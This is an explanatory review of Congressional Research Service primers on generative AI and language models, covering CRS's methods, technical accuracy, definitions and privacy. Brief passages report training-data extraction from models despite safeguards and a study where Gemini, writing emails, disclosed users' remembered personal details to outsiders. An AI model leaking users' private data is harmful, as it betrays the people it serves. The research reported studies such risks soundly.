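# Congressional Research Service primers on generative AI and large language models

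## What are these primers, and how does CRS produce them?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the research staff of the United States Congress. It works for Members and committees of both parties and takes direction only from Congress. Since early 2023, its analysts have published a series of short primers on generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in data. Many cover large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. CRS writes the primers for legislators and aides who have little time and no technical training.

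Two of the documents are broader than the others. The privacy primer, CRS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* (2023), is an eight-page report by the analyst Kristen Busch on how developers collect and use data and what Congress could do about it. The generative AI overview is a two-page introduction by her colleague Laurie Harris, first published as CRS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By April 2025 it was in its fifth version, CRS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

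### Options without recommendations

CRS employs about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1, a political news and data service. Besides publishing documents, CRS answers about 75,000 private questions from congressional offices each year. (That count comes from Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026), an AI-written account of a hearing, so it deserves some caution.) Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, described the agency's work to the Committee on House Administration, which oversees CRS, as a promise to be nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and timely. The committee published the exchange in *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. In the same exchange, its chairman, Bryan Steil, noted that the statute behind CRS guarantees its research independence.

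The first two promises explain why the primers end with "considerations for Congress" and never with advice, which is their most distinctive feature. Both parties share the CRS staff, so if the analysts backed one party's bill, they couldn't expect the other party to keep asking for their help. They therefore lay out what Congress could do, often with the drawbacks, without recommending a choice.

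In the 2023 version of the generative AI overview, for example, Harris asked whether the deployment of generative models in high-risk scenarios, such as mental health therapy or forensic sketches, should "be restricted." The April 2025 version says that "Congress might consider" whether such deployment "requires restrictions," and "Questions for Congress" in the title became "Considerations for Congress." Neither version gives an answer, though the 2023 wording states the issue somewhat more directly.

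Readers outside Congress sometimes mistake the options in a CRS primer for recommendations. When the privacy primer came out, the trade outlet MeriTalk wrote that Congress "should look to the state of data privacy laws" in deciding how to regulate AI, and called this the primer's bottom line. Busch had written only that Congress "may consider enacting comprehensive federal privacy legislation."

Still, CRS analysts have to choose which options to list, and they choose differently. Christopher Zirpoli's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) includes a "wait-and-see approach" that would leave the matter to the courts. Busch lists only actions Congress might take: requiring consent, funding research, and giving agencies new powers. She mentions costs and practical problems, but doesn't list doing nothing as an option. Her paper is therefore less useful than his to a Member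 who thinks existing law is good enough.

### Formats, versions and public access

CRS publishes in a few fixed formats, and the letters at the start of a document's number identify which one it is. Reports (R) are the long format, and some are much longer than the eight-page privacy primer. An In Focus (IF) introduces one subject in about two pages. A Legal Sidebar (LSB) addresses a legal question, usually in four or five pages. Insights (IN) are brief notes on current developments. CRS also produces infographics (IG), videos and podcasts.

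A document keeps its number when CRS revises it, and a line at the foot of the text gives the version. The privacy primer is marked "VERSION 1" and "NEW"; the latest known text of the overview is marked "VERSION 5" and "UPDATED." Version 5 has no list of changes, so readers have to compare versions to see what Harris changed. A document does get a new number when its format changes. For example, CRS's catalogue of its own AI publications was an Insight in February 2025, CRS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and had become a report by November 2026, CRS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The later catalogue lists about 75 products, seven of them under generative AI.

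CRS has no schedule for revising the primers. A library catalogue entry for the antitrust paper, Cho, Harris and Zhu's *Competition and antitrust concerns related to generative AI* (2025), gives its frequency as "Updated irregularly," a description that fits all of them. The copyright paper has changed most visibly. CRS released the original version of *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* on February 24, 2023, three months before the privacy primer, then revised it twice within three days in May as the law developed. The latest version is dated November 17, 2026.

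For most of its history, CRS wrote only for Congress, and outsiders got copies from a friendly congressional office or a reseller. The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2018 directed the Library of Congress to put the nonconfidential reports on a public website. Confidential answers to Members are not published. The public reports have no copyright protection in the United States, so anyone may reproduce a whole report without permission, except for images or other material from third parties. Reports are still resold, and LegiStorm, a commercial service, has offered the five-page copyright paper for $24.95.

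The newest of CRS's main products on generative AI is *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), which CRS files under AI in general.

| Product | Format and number | Author | First published | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Legal Sidebar LSB10922 | Zirpoli | February 24, 2023 | November 17, 2026 |
| Privacy primer | Report R47569 | Busch | May 23, 2023 | None |
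| Generative AI overview | In Focus IF12426 | Harris | June 9, 2023 | April 2, 2025 (version 5) |
| Competition and antitrust | In Focus IF12968 | Cho and colleagues | April 16, 2025 | November 17, 2026 |
| AI taxonomy | Infographic IG10077 | Harris and others | April 25, 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer | In Focus IF13051 | Harris | July 1, 2025 | None |
| Companion chatbots | Report R49189 | Greene-Sanders | August 14, 2026 | None |

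The May 2023 text of the privacy primer names Busch as its only author, and Laurie Harris credited only her when citing it a few weeks later. But CRS's November 2026 catalogue credits the same report to Ling Zhu and Harris, without explanation. Congressional staff use these names to find out whom to call, so the most likely reason is that Busch no longer covers the subject and Zhu and Harris have taken it over. The new names could also indicate a new edition, but none after version 1 is known. Citations of the 2023 text should credit Busch.

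### What happened when CRS tried language models itself

On June 25, 2026, the Committee on House Administration questioned Donfried about how CRS uses AI in its own work. In the committee's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Steil described, for comparison, a tool that Representative Keith Self's office had built to summarize bills, recommend floor strategies and draft a regulatory impact statement. He said it cost less than a dollar to run but gave no figure for how often it was right.

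Donfried had such a figure for other tools, which CRS tested on the official bill summaries it writes for Congress.gov. The agency has a large backlog of these summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that CRS tried six models on about 1,000 bills and judged the results for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Less than 3% of the roughly 3,000 summaries, or fewer than 90, met its standards.

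Several committee members took this as a warning about AI in general. Representative Julie Johnson said it showed that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about its accuracy. The test is weak evidence for that view, at least as it applies to AI in 2026. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, a newsletter article about the hearing, points out that Donfried's written testimony dates the test to fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) and that CRS used the free versions of popular products. Those models were about two years old by the time of the hearing, a very long time in this field. Donfried also said little about the method. The 3% figure is hard to interpret without the instructions CRS gave the models, or a count of how many first drafts by human analysts would pass the same review.

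Donfried explained that a proper bill summary covers both what the bill does and how it would change existing law. A model given only the bill lacks information it needs for the second part, and a better model would still need access to the statutes.

CRS has lowered its ambitions since the test. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that the agency was developing five generative models for summaries and hoped to use them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). By 2026 Donfried was talking about splitting the job into steps and automating some of them, starting with identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. Her staff already use AI to write code for graphics and to sort public comments on regulations by whether they support the rule.

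CRS needs more money to do anything larger. It asked for $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers and for models that can handle confidential material. The Library of Congress separately asked for $5.4 million to build an AI platform that CRS would share, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). In fiscal 2027, CRS plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot over twelve months. That test should be far more informative than the first one if CRS publishes its scoring method.

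### The complaint that CRS is slow

The backlog is also the basis of the best-documented recent criticism of CRS. Twelve analysts write the bill summaries, and First Branch Forecast reports that thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. The newsletter attributes this partly to habit. Even when a House committee has posted a bill's text on its own site, CRS sometimes waits to start until the Government Publishing Office issues it, which can delay the summary by hours or even weeks. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, starts from whatever official source it can find. The newsletter's publisher, the American Governance Institute, made a similar case for timelier analysis in *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026), a letter it sent to the committee before the hearing, so both criticisms come from the same organization.

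Answering a question from Steil, Donfried said that the agency's values do conflict and that accuracy comes first. If an office wants a fully cited memo by an impossible deadline, her staff call back to ask what the Member most urgently needs to know, then deliver that much on time. According to Citizen Portal, CRS also told the committee that it summarizes about 97% of the bills that go to the floor, typically a day ahead. This is a good answer about the bills that Congress votes on, but it doesn't address the complaint about waiting for the official printed text.

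How long the primers stay up without revision is a bigger problem than how fast CRS writes them. The privacy primer appeared about six months after ChatGPT, which is quick for a reviewed government document, but three and a half years later it still lists Bard as Google's chatbot.

### Model, training, fine-tuning, parameter, token

The technical parts of the primers use five key terms. A *model* is a program that uses a very large set of stored numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Those numbers are the *parameters*, which Harris defines as "numbers in the model that determine how inputs are converted to outputs." *Training* sets the parameters. A computer repeatedly runs the model on example data, measures how far its output is from what the data contain, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. *Fine-tuning* is further training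 of an already trained model on new data, for instance to make a general model better at answering medical questions. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a piece of a word. Busch says a token is about three quarters of a word and uses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example of scale. It had about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words.

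## How do the primers explain language models, and is the explanation right?

In CRS's generative AI overview, Harris explains language models in less than a page, mostly through their history. Developers first used recurrent neural networks, which improved a great deal in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced a new design, the Transformer. Since then, developers have built much larger Transformers and trained them on much more data. The history and most of the explanation are right, but one sentence, which describes what a model does with text, is misleading.

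### From recurrent networks to the Transformer

A recurrent network processes text one word at a time, in order. After each word it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which has to carry everything useful from the words before. Harris writes that these networks lose context over long passages, train slowly and are hard to scale up. She doesn't explain why, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, sets out the common cause of these problems. Each hidden state depends on the previous one, so a computer can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499, and adding processors doesn't help much. Anything important in word 1 also has to survive 499 updates to affect word 500.

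The Transformer gets rid of this chain by using an operation called attention. Take the sentence "The senator who met the farmers was late." To process "was," a model needs to connect it with "senator," five words back, and not with "farmers." For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "was" with the key of every word it can use, which gives each of them a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions. In a trained model "senator" should get a large weight here. The whole operation fits in one line:

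Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Harris describes attention as a way to detect how data elements "influence and depend on each other," even at a distance, which summarizes the formula well.

She is also right that the design trains faster. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Her phrase "highly scalable" needs a qualification, because attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

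### "Whole sentences"

Harris writes that Transformers "process a sequence of whole sentences rather than analyzing word by word." She had already used nearly the same words in the June 2023 version and in a footnote to a longer CRS report that August.

Suppose a user types "The subcommittee voted to" and the model continues the sentence. The software first splits the prompt into five tokens, one for each word except "subcommittee", which becomes two. The probabilities below are invented.

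| Step | Tokens so far | Most likely next tokens | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The / sub / committee / voted / to | advance 45%, reject 20%, post 10% | advance |
| 2 | The / sub / committee / voted / to / advance | the 70%, a 12%, it 8% | the |
| 3 | The / sub / committee / voted / to / advance / the | bill 60%, measure 20%, nomination 10% | bill |

In step 1 the model processes all five tokens of the prompt in parallel. Harris's wording is accurate here, except that the prompt isn't a whole sentence and doesn't need to be. The model would process half a sentence or a 50-page bill in the same way. After that, the model produces one token at a time. Each new token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from all the text so far. If the software had picked "post" in step 1 (it doesn't always pick the likeliest token), the next token would probably have been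 "pone," and the sentence would have continued differently.

Engineers call these two phases prefill and decode, and *FlowPrefill* (2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, describes them the same way. *AlignedServe* (2026), another paper on the subject, reports that prefill can take as little as 1/200 of the resources that decoding takes when a system handles few requests at once.

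Harris's wording probably comes from translation, the task for which Vaswani and colleagues built the first Transformer. One half of their model took in a whole English sentence, and the other half produced the German translation one token at a time. Most current language models have only the second half. Training does run in parallel, since the model predicts every token of a passage at once, using only the tokens before each one.

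The overview's most serious technical omission is that it never mentions next-token prediction. Harris warns that models produce false statements but doesn't explain why. A model produces likely continuations of a text, and even a very likely continuation can be false. Developers can train a model to be more accurate or connect it to a search engine, but the basic process has no step that checks whether a sentence is true before the user sees it.

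### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Most of Harris's revisions are improvements. In 2023 she wrote that processing whole sentences helps Transformers "'remember' past information," a description that fits a recurrent network's hidden state better than it fits attention. Version 5 drops that description. It also introduces multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text, and names two security risks, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

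It also adds reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024. Harris says they use a "chain-of-thought technique" but doesn't explain what that is. A reasoning model produces intermediate steps before its answer. Those steps become part of the text so far (see the table above), so every later token can build on them.

One revision made the text less clear. In 2023 Harris wrote that models had "capability overhang," meaning "hidden capabilities that their developers and users did not anticipate" but that were emerging as the models grew. In 2025 she changed the term to "emergent abilities" and kept nearly the same definition, but the two terms mean different things. An overhang consists of abilities that a model already has but that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet," as Harris correctly defined it in the August 2023 report. *Emergent Abilities of Large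 Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Both kinds of surprise, overhang and emergence, are possible because developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The two call for different policies. If the worry is overhang, Congress would want more testing of models already on the market, but emergence is a reason to worry about the next model, which nobody can test yet.

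### Is emergence real?

Harris presents emergent abilities as established fact. The source she links is a March 2023 Quanta Magazine article, published before the main challenge to the idea.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that challenge later in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p⁵. (This treats the digits as independent, which they aren't quite.) If p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% across a series of increasingly large models, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but on a chart of fully correct answers the models seem to acquire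 arithmetic rather suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in arithmetic disappeared. Using a larger set of test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

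The best reply is an experiment by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve test sets, performance rose smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, which cover school and professional exams and math word problems, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. They repeated the analysis on the two exam sets with continuous scores, as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended, and still found a threshold. One of those scores, the Brier score, improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

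Later work also suggests that some jumps may be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. So the way tests are scored explains many of the famous cases, probably most of those on BIG-Bench, but not all of them.

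Even the evidence for emergence doesn't support Harris's phrase "as the models grow larger." Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size. They also point out that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a broad exam because it had more and better training data. A law that used parameter count to decide which models might have unexpected abilities would miss models like LLaMA-13B.

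The smooth curves shouldn't reassure legislators too much. For many purposes an almost correct answer is useless, so it matters when a model starts getting the whole answer right. The lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that evaluators can often predict when this will happen if they give partial credit.

### Three sets of definitions

In April 2025 CRS published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy* (Harris, Wells and Madrid, 2025), an infographic on AI terms, because drafters kept asking which ones to define and how. Some of its definitions differ from those in the overview and in CRS's privacy primer.

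| Term | Privacy primer (2023) | Overview (2025) | Taxonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | AI that can generate new content by learning patterns from existing data | Models, particularly machine-learning models with large training sets, that can generate new content | Systems that can generate content from prompts, using techniques such as neural networks |
| LLM | A subset of generative AI that can recognize, predict, translate, summarize and generate language | Systems that aim to model language, sometimes with millions or billions of parameters | A category of foundation model that learns from text and generates it |
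| Foundation model | A model that trains on large amounts of data and suits various tasks | A model with large and diverse training data that suits a wide range of tasks | A *generative* model with large and diverse training data that developers can fine-tune for many tasks |

Harris and colleagues warn that there are no "universally agreed-upon bright lines or hierarchies among terms," and CRS's own documents use "general-purpose" in different ways. Busch uses it for applications like ChatGPT, which developers build on top of LLMs, while the taxonomy uses it for the underlying models, of which LLMs are one kind.

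Suppose a bill required every provider of "general-purpose AI" to report on its training data. The duty would fall on whoever offers the application under Busch's usage, but on whoever trained the model under the taxonomy. OpenAI does both, but Khan Academy and Duolingo, which Busch lists among the companies that put ChatGPT into their services, would need to know which meaning Congress intended. The definitions of a foundation model also differ. A large model that hospitals adapt to classify X-rays, and that generates nothing, qualifies under the overview's definition but not under the taxonomy's, because the taxonomy's last entry includes the word "generative".

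Copying an existing definition doesn't always solve the problem. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Busch quotes in a footnote, defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions." It doesn't mention generating content, so a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's poem, technically a long series of predictions, fits the definition. A definition can also be too easy to avoid. The CHAT Act, a bill Greene-Sanders describes in her report on companion chatbots, counts a chatbot as a companion only if its "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction or something similar. Many people use general-purpose chatbots for company, but the developers could say that this isn't the chatbots' primary purpose.

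Naming a specific technique is even riskier. Congress named one in the title of the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, a 2020 law on research into synthetic media. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve. Within about two years, the best-known image generators used a different method, diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

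### Small errors in the privacy primer

Busch's primer also leaves out diffusion. Its examples of generative techniques are GANs and generative pre-trained transformers, the "GPT" in ChatGPT. The list isn't wrong, since she introduces it with "such as," but it omits the technique Stable Diffusion used to generate the picture of the Library of Congress on the same page.

Busch also makes two plain errors. She lists NVIDIA's NeMo as a chatbot, but it is a toolkit that developers use to build and customize language models. She dates "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a well-known critique of large language models, to March 2023. It appeared in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, so a reader who trusts the footnote would think researchers raised these concerns only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

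She defines parameters as "variables that influence properties of the training and resulting model," which is too vague to be useful. Harris's definition is much better. None of this affects the policy options in the primer.

### What later CRS products add

CRS's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper about one Chinese company, has the fullest account of how developers build recent models. Harris explains three methods there that her overview leaves out.

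*Mixture of experts* is a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each input. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Harris correctly writes that this makes the model cheaper to run. Harris also writes that it reduces the memory needed for training, which is doubtful because the main saving is in computation, and the machines still have to store all 671 billion parameters.

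*Distillation* means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model, R1, to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Harris's explanation is clear and correct, and it shows why a developer might object to competitors collecting its chatbot's output. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this.

Harris's explanation of *automated reinforcement learning* is harder to follow. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. Harris contrasts DeepSeek's algorithm, group-relative policy optimization, with the use of human testers, as if the algorithm replaced them. Automatic scoring, not the algorithm, replaces the testers, and it works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. The algorithm has the model answer the same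 question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

In her August 2026 report, Greene-Sanders explains that after a model has learned to predict the next word, developers often fine-tune it with human feedback, rewarding the responses that people prefer. She also describes retrieval, in which a model looks up outside information before answering, as Google's Gemini does with Google Search. Her account is the best short explanation of chatbot training in these products, but it appears in a report on AI companions, partly in a footnote, where an aide who wants to know how ChatGPT works is unlikely to look. Adding two sentences from it to the overview would fill the overview's largest gap.

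### What the overview lacks in December 2026

The overview describes a user entering a prompt and a model returning content. Harris doesn't mention agents, which developers also sell by late 2026. Agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, sometimes for hours. They search the web, run programs, check the results and decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may already have acted on a mistake, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, before anyone reads its output.

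Harris also doesn't discuss alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, or loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop one. The dangers she lists are false or biased output, attacks and misuse, the storage of data abroad and the effect on jobs. Her passage on emergent abilities comes closest, but she doesn't connect them to safety. Schaeffer and colleagues, who doubt that such abilities exist, note that the question matters for safety because a larger model might acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. The primer is only two pages long, but a Member of Congress who relied on it would not learn that many researchers worry about these risks.

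The overview's account of what models can do is also out of date. Harris cites a 2024 finding that LLMs had passed human performance on traditional English-language benchmarks, and adds that reasoning models "still frequently make mistakes." Since then, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI, have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention the proof, then ask how often such models fail at easy things.

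Researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop occurs because each additional question is another chance to make a mistake. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than a typical user would see.

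"Frequently" is therefore too strong for the best models on simple questions, but an office that runs the same task thousands of times can still expect failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Harris introduces multimodal models as an advance without any warning, although the best models still make most of their simple mistakes on images.

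## What does the privacy primer say about personal data, and what has happened since?

Developers of language models collect personal data by gathering text and images from the web and by keeping what people type into chatbots. In the Congressional Research Service privacy primer, Busch describes both practices and lists what Congress could do about them. Her account of web data is mostly right, apart from one large number, but her account of chatbots is short and doesn't cover much of what has happened since.

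Most training data comes from web scraping, the automated collection of content from web pages. Busch names three datasets. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. Google researchers made C4, short for "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus," by cleaning up Common Crawl's text for April 2019 (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). LAION pairs billions of images with descriptions. Busch cites a Washington Post investigation that found state voter registration records among the sites in C4.

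Some developers still work this way. The technical report on an open model, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes training data mostly from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from 2013. A page that its owner took down in 2015 could therefore be in the training data of a 2025 model.

### The 45 terabytes

Busch writes that the model behind ChatGPT "trained, in part, on over 45 terabytes of text data." Her source is OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), where 45 terabytes is the size of the Common Crawl text before filtering. OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled a set of high-quality texts, removed near-duplicates, and had 570 gigabytes left.

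45,000 GB ÷ 570 GB ≈ 79

OpenAI thus discarded about 78 of every 79 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues describe the 45 terabytes as compressed text but don't say whether the 570 gigabytes are compressed too. The 570 gigabytes probably are, since they work out to about 1.4 bytes per token and an English token averages around four characters. If so, the two sizes are directly comparable.

The 570 gigabytes came to about 410 billion tokens, but OpenAI didn't use all of them. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and 60% of those, or 180 billion, came from Common Crawl, which is only 44% of the filtered text. The rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia, and GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. Altogether, GPT-3 trained on roughly 0.6% of the text in Busch's figure.

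The 45 terabytes is still a fair measure of how much of other people's writing OpenAI collected. The filtering did little for privacy because it selected for quality, so a well-written page with somebody's phone number on it would pass.

### Can a model reproduce personal data?

Busch says some models may reveal personal information from their training data, and cites Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, generate 600,000 passages, and ranked these by several signs of memorization, in which a model stores a passage of its training data and can reproduce it. Then they checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked passages against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data.

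Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorized text. Forty-six included the names of individuals who weren't in the news, and 32 included contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Carlini and colleagues had picked the passages most likely to be memorized, so the one-third share doesn't show how often the model leaks memorized text. It isn't an upper limit either, because they found that better prompts brought out much more.

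Newer estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the open Pythia models on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Given the text that came just before each one, the largest model they tested completed 13.6% exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. Email addresses were the easiest to complete, at nearly 20% for the largest model.

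Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, ran a similar test in 32 languages and found far lower rates. Their largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases, the preceding text gave the answer away, for instance by including a fax number one digit different from the phone number. Without such hints, the rate was close to zero.

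They disagree mainly about what counts as memorization. If a page introduces Jane Doe of Acme, a model can guess her work email without having seen it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each result with similar text that the model can't have seen. On Wikipedia, one model completed unseen ten-token passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of its apparent memorization was just good prediction. Email addresses and phone numbers are also short, and Subramani and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 13.6% is probably too high.

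Luo and colleagues probably go too far the other way when they call leakage rare. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times without naming anyone, and it produced 374 distinct email addresses from its training data. These came from Enron's emails, where the same addresses recur constantly, which makes them easier to extract. Some may also be lucky guesses. A correct guess is as bad for the person concerned as a memorized address, but the difference matters to legislators because removing an address from the training data prevents only memorization.

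There is less evidence about deployed models, whose developers rarely publish their training data. Google searched the memorized output of its own models for personal information and found none, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models from 2025, despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about personal data, because famous books appear in many copies online, unlike most private phone numbers. Busch's cautious wording, "may reveal", still holds.

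### What users type into chatbots

Busch warns that a user might tell a chatbot about a health problem without realizing that the company can store the conversation and train on it. She says "many" chatbots' terms allow this. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. (For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice in the chat window.) Anthropic was the last to switch, having trained only on the chats of people who had opted in until September 2025.

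The policies differ more on other points. Anthropic keeps chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out of training. Google keeps them for 18 months by default, but keeps chats that its human reviewers have read for three years. Microsoft says it doesn't train on the chats of users under 18, and Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, while the other four companies appear to train on some children's chats. Only Microsoft describes removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The companies may do less with chats than their policies allow.

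Many chatbots now also remember details from one conversation to the next, and some can send email. Busch discusses neither feature. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) combined the two by having Google's Gemini write emails for a user. Gemini gave outsiders 71% of the remembered personal details at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage, although the user hadn't mentioned them in that conversation. This was a small demonstration with one assistant, and the overall leakage rate was lower, at 31.9%.

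Two incidents show that conversations can become public without any memorization. In 2025 more than 300,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became public, some with names and passwords in them. Greene-Sanders writes in her companion chatbot report that they "were leaked," but the headline of the Forbes article she cites says that xAI "published" them. A leak suggests a break-in, and the usual remedy, better security, wouldn't help if xAI itself put the chats online. King and colleagues report that OpenAI also let search engines index chats that users had shared, and withdrew the feature after complaints.

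The other incident began in October 2026, when Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy and its users' chats became an asset that could be sold. State attorneys general asked the court to protect the chats (Law360, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). By late November, objections had come from 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The data included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and the attorneys general said the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

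The auction was due on December 1, and Constantin reported that the only disclosed bidder had existed for just a day before it was selected. Any sale needs the court's approval. Leaving the children's chats out of the sale would answer the states' strongest objection, but the promise the states cite also covered adults. Under bankruptcy law, a judge can approve a sale that departs from the seller's privacy policy after an ombudsman is appointed to examine the consequences. Neither Busch nor Greene-Sanders considers what should happen to chats when a company fails.

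### The options, in 2023 and 2026

Greene-Sanders's report covers only chatbots, so it has less about the web. Unlike Busch, she lists as an option taking no further action or leaving the matter to the states.

| Option | Objection in the privacy primer (2023) | In the companion chatbot report (2026)? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive privacy law | None specific to it | Yes, with pending bills |
| Notice and consent | Some scholars doubt that it works | Yes; implicit consent would be enough |
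| Opt-out | Cumbersome, and may not cover scraped data | Yes, or opt-in |
| Deletion and retention limits | Practical difficulties for users and companies | Yes |
| More agency powers | None | No, but it describes an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Limits on scraping | Could hurt researchers and journalists | No |
| Research on privacy technology | Smaller datasets may increase bias | No; research on social effects instead |

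The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Greene-Sanders counts at least 19 states that have passed their own, and King and colleagues had already counted 20 in 2025. Supporters of a federal law put the number at 22 in June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The counts vary with the date and which laws people consider comprehensive.

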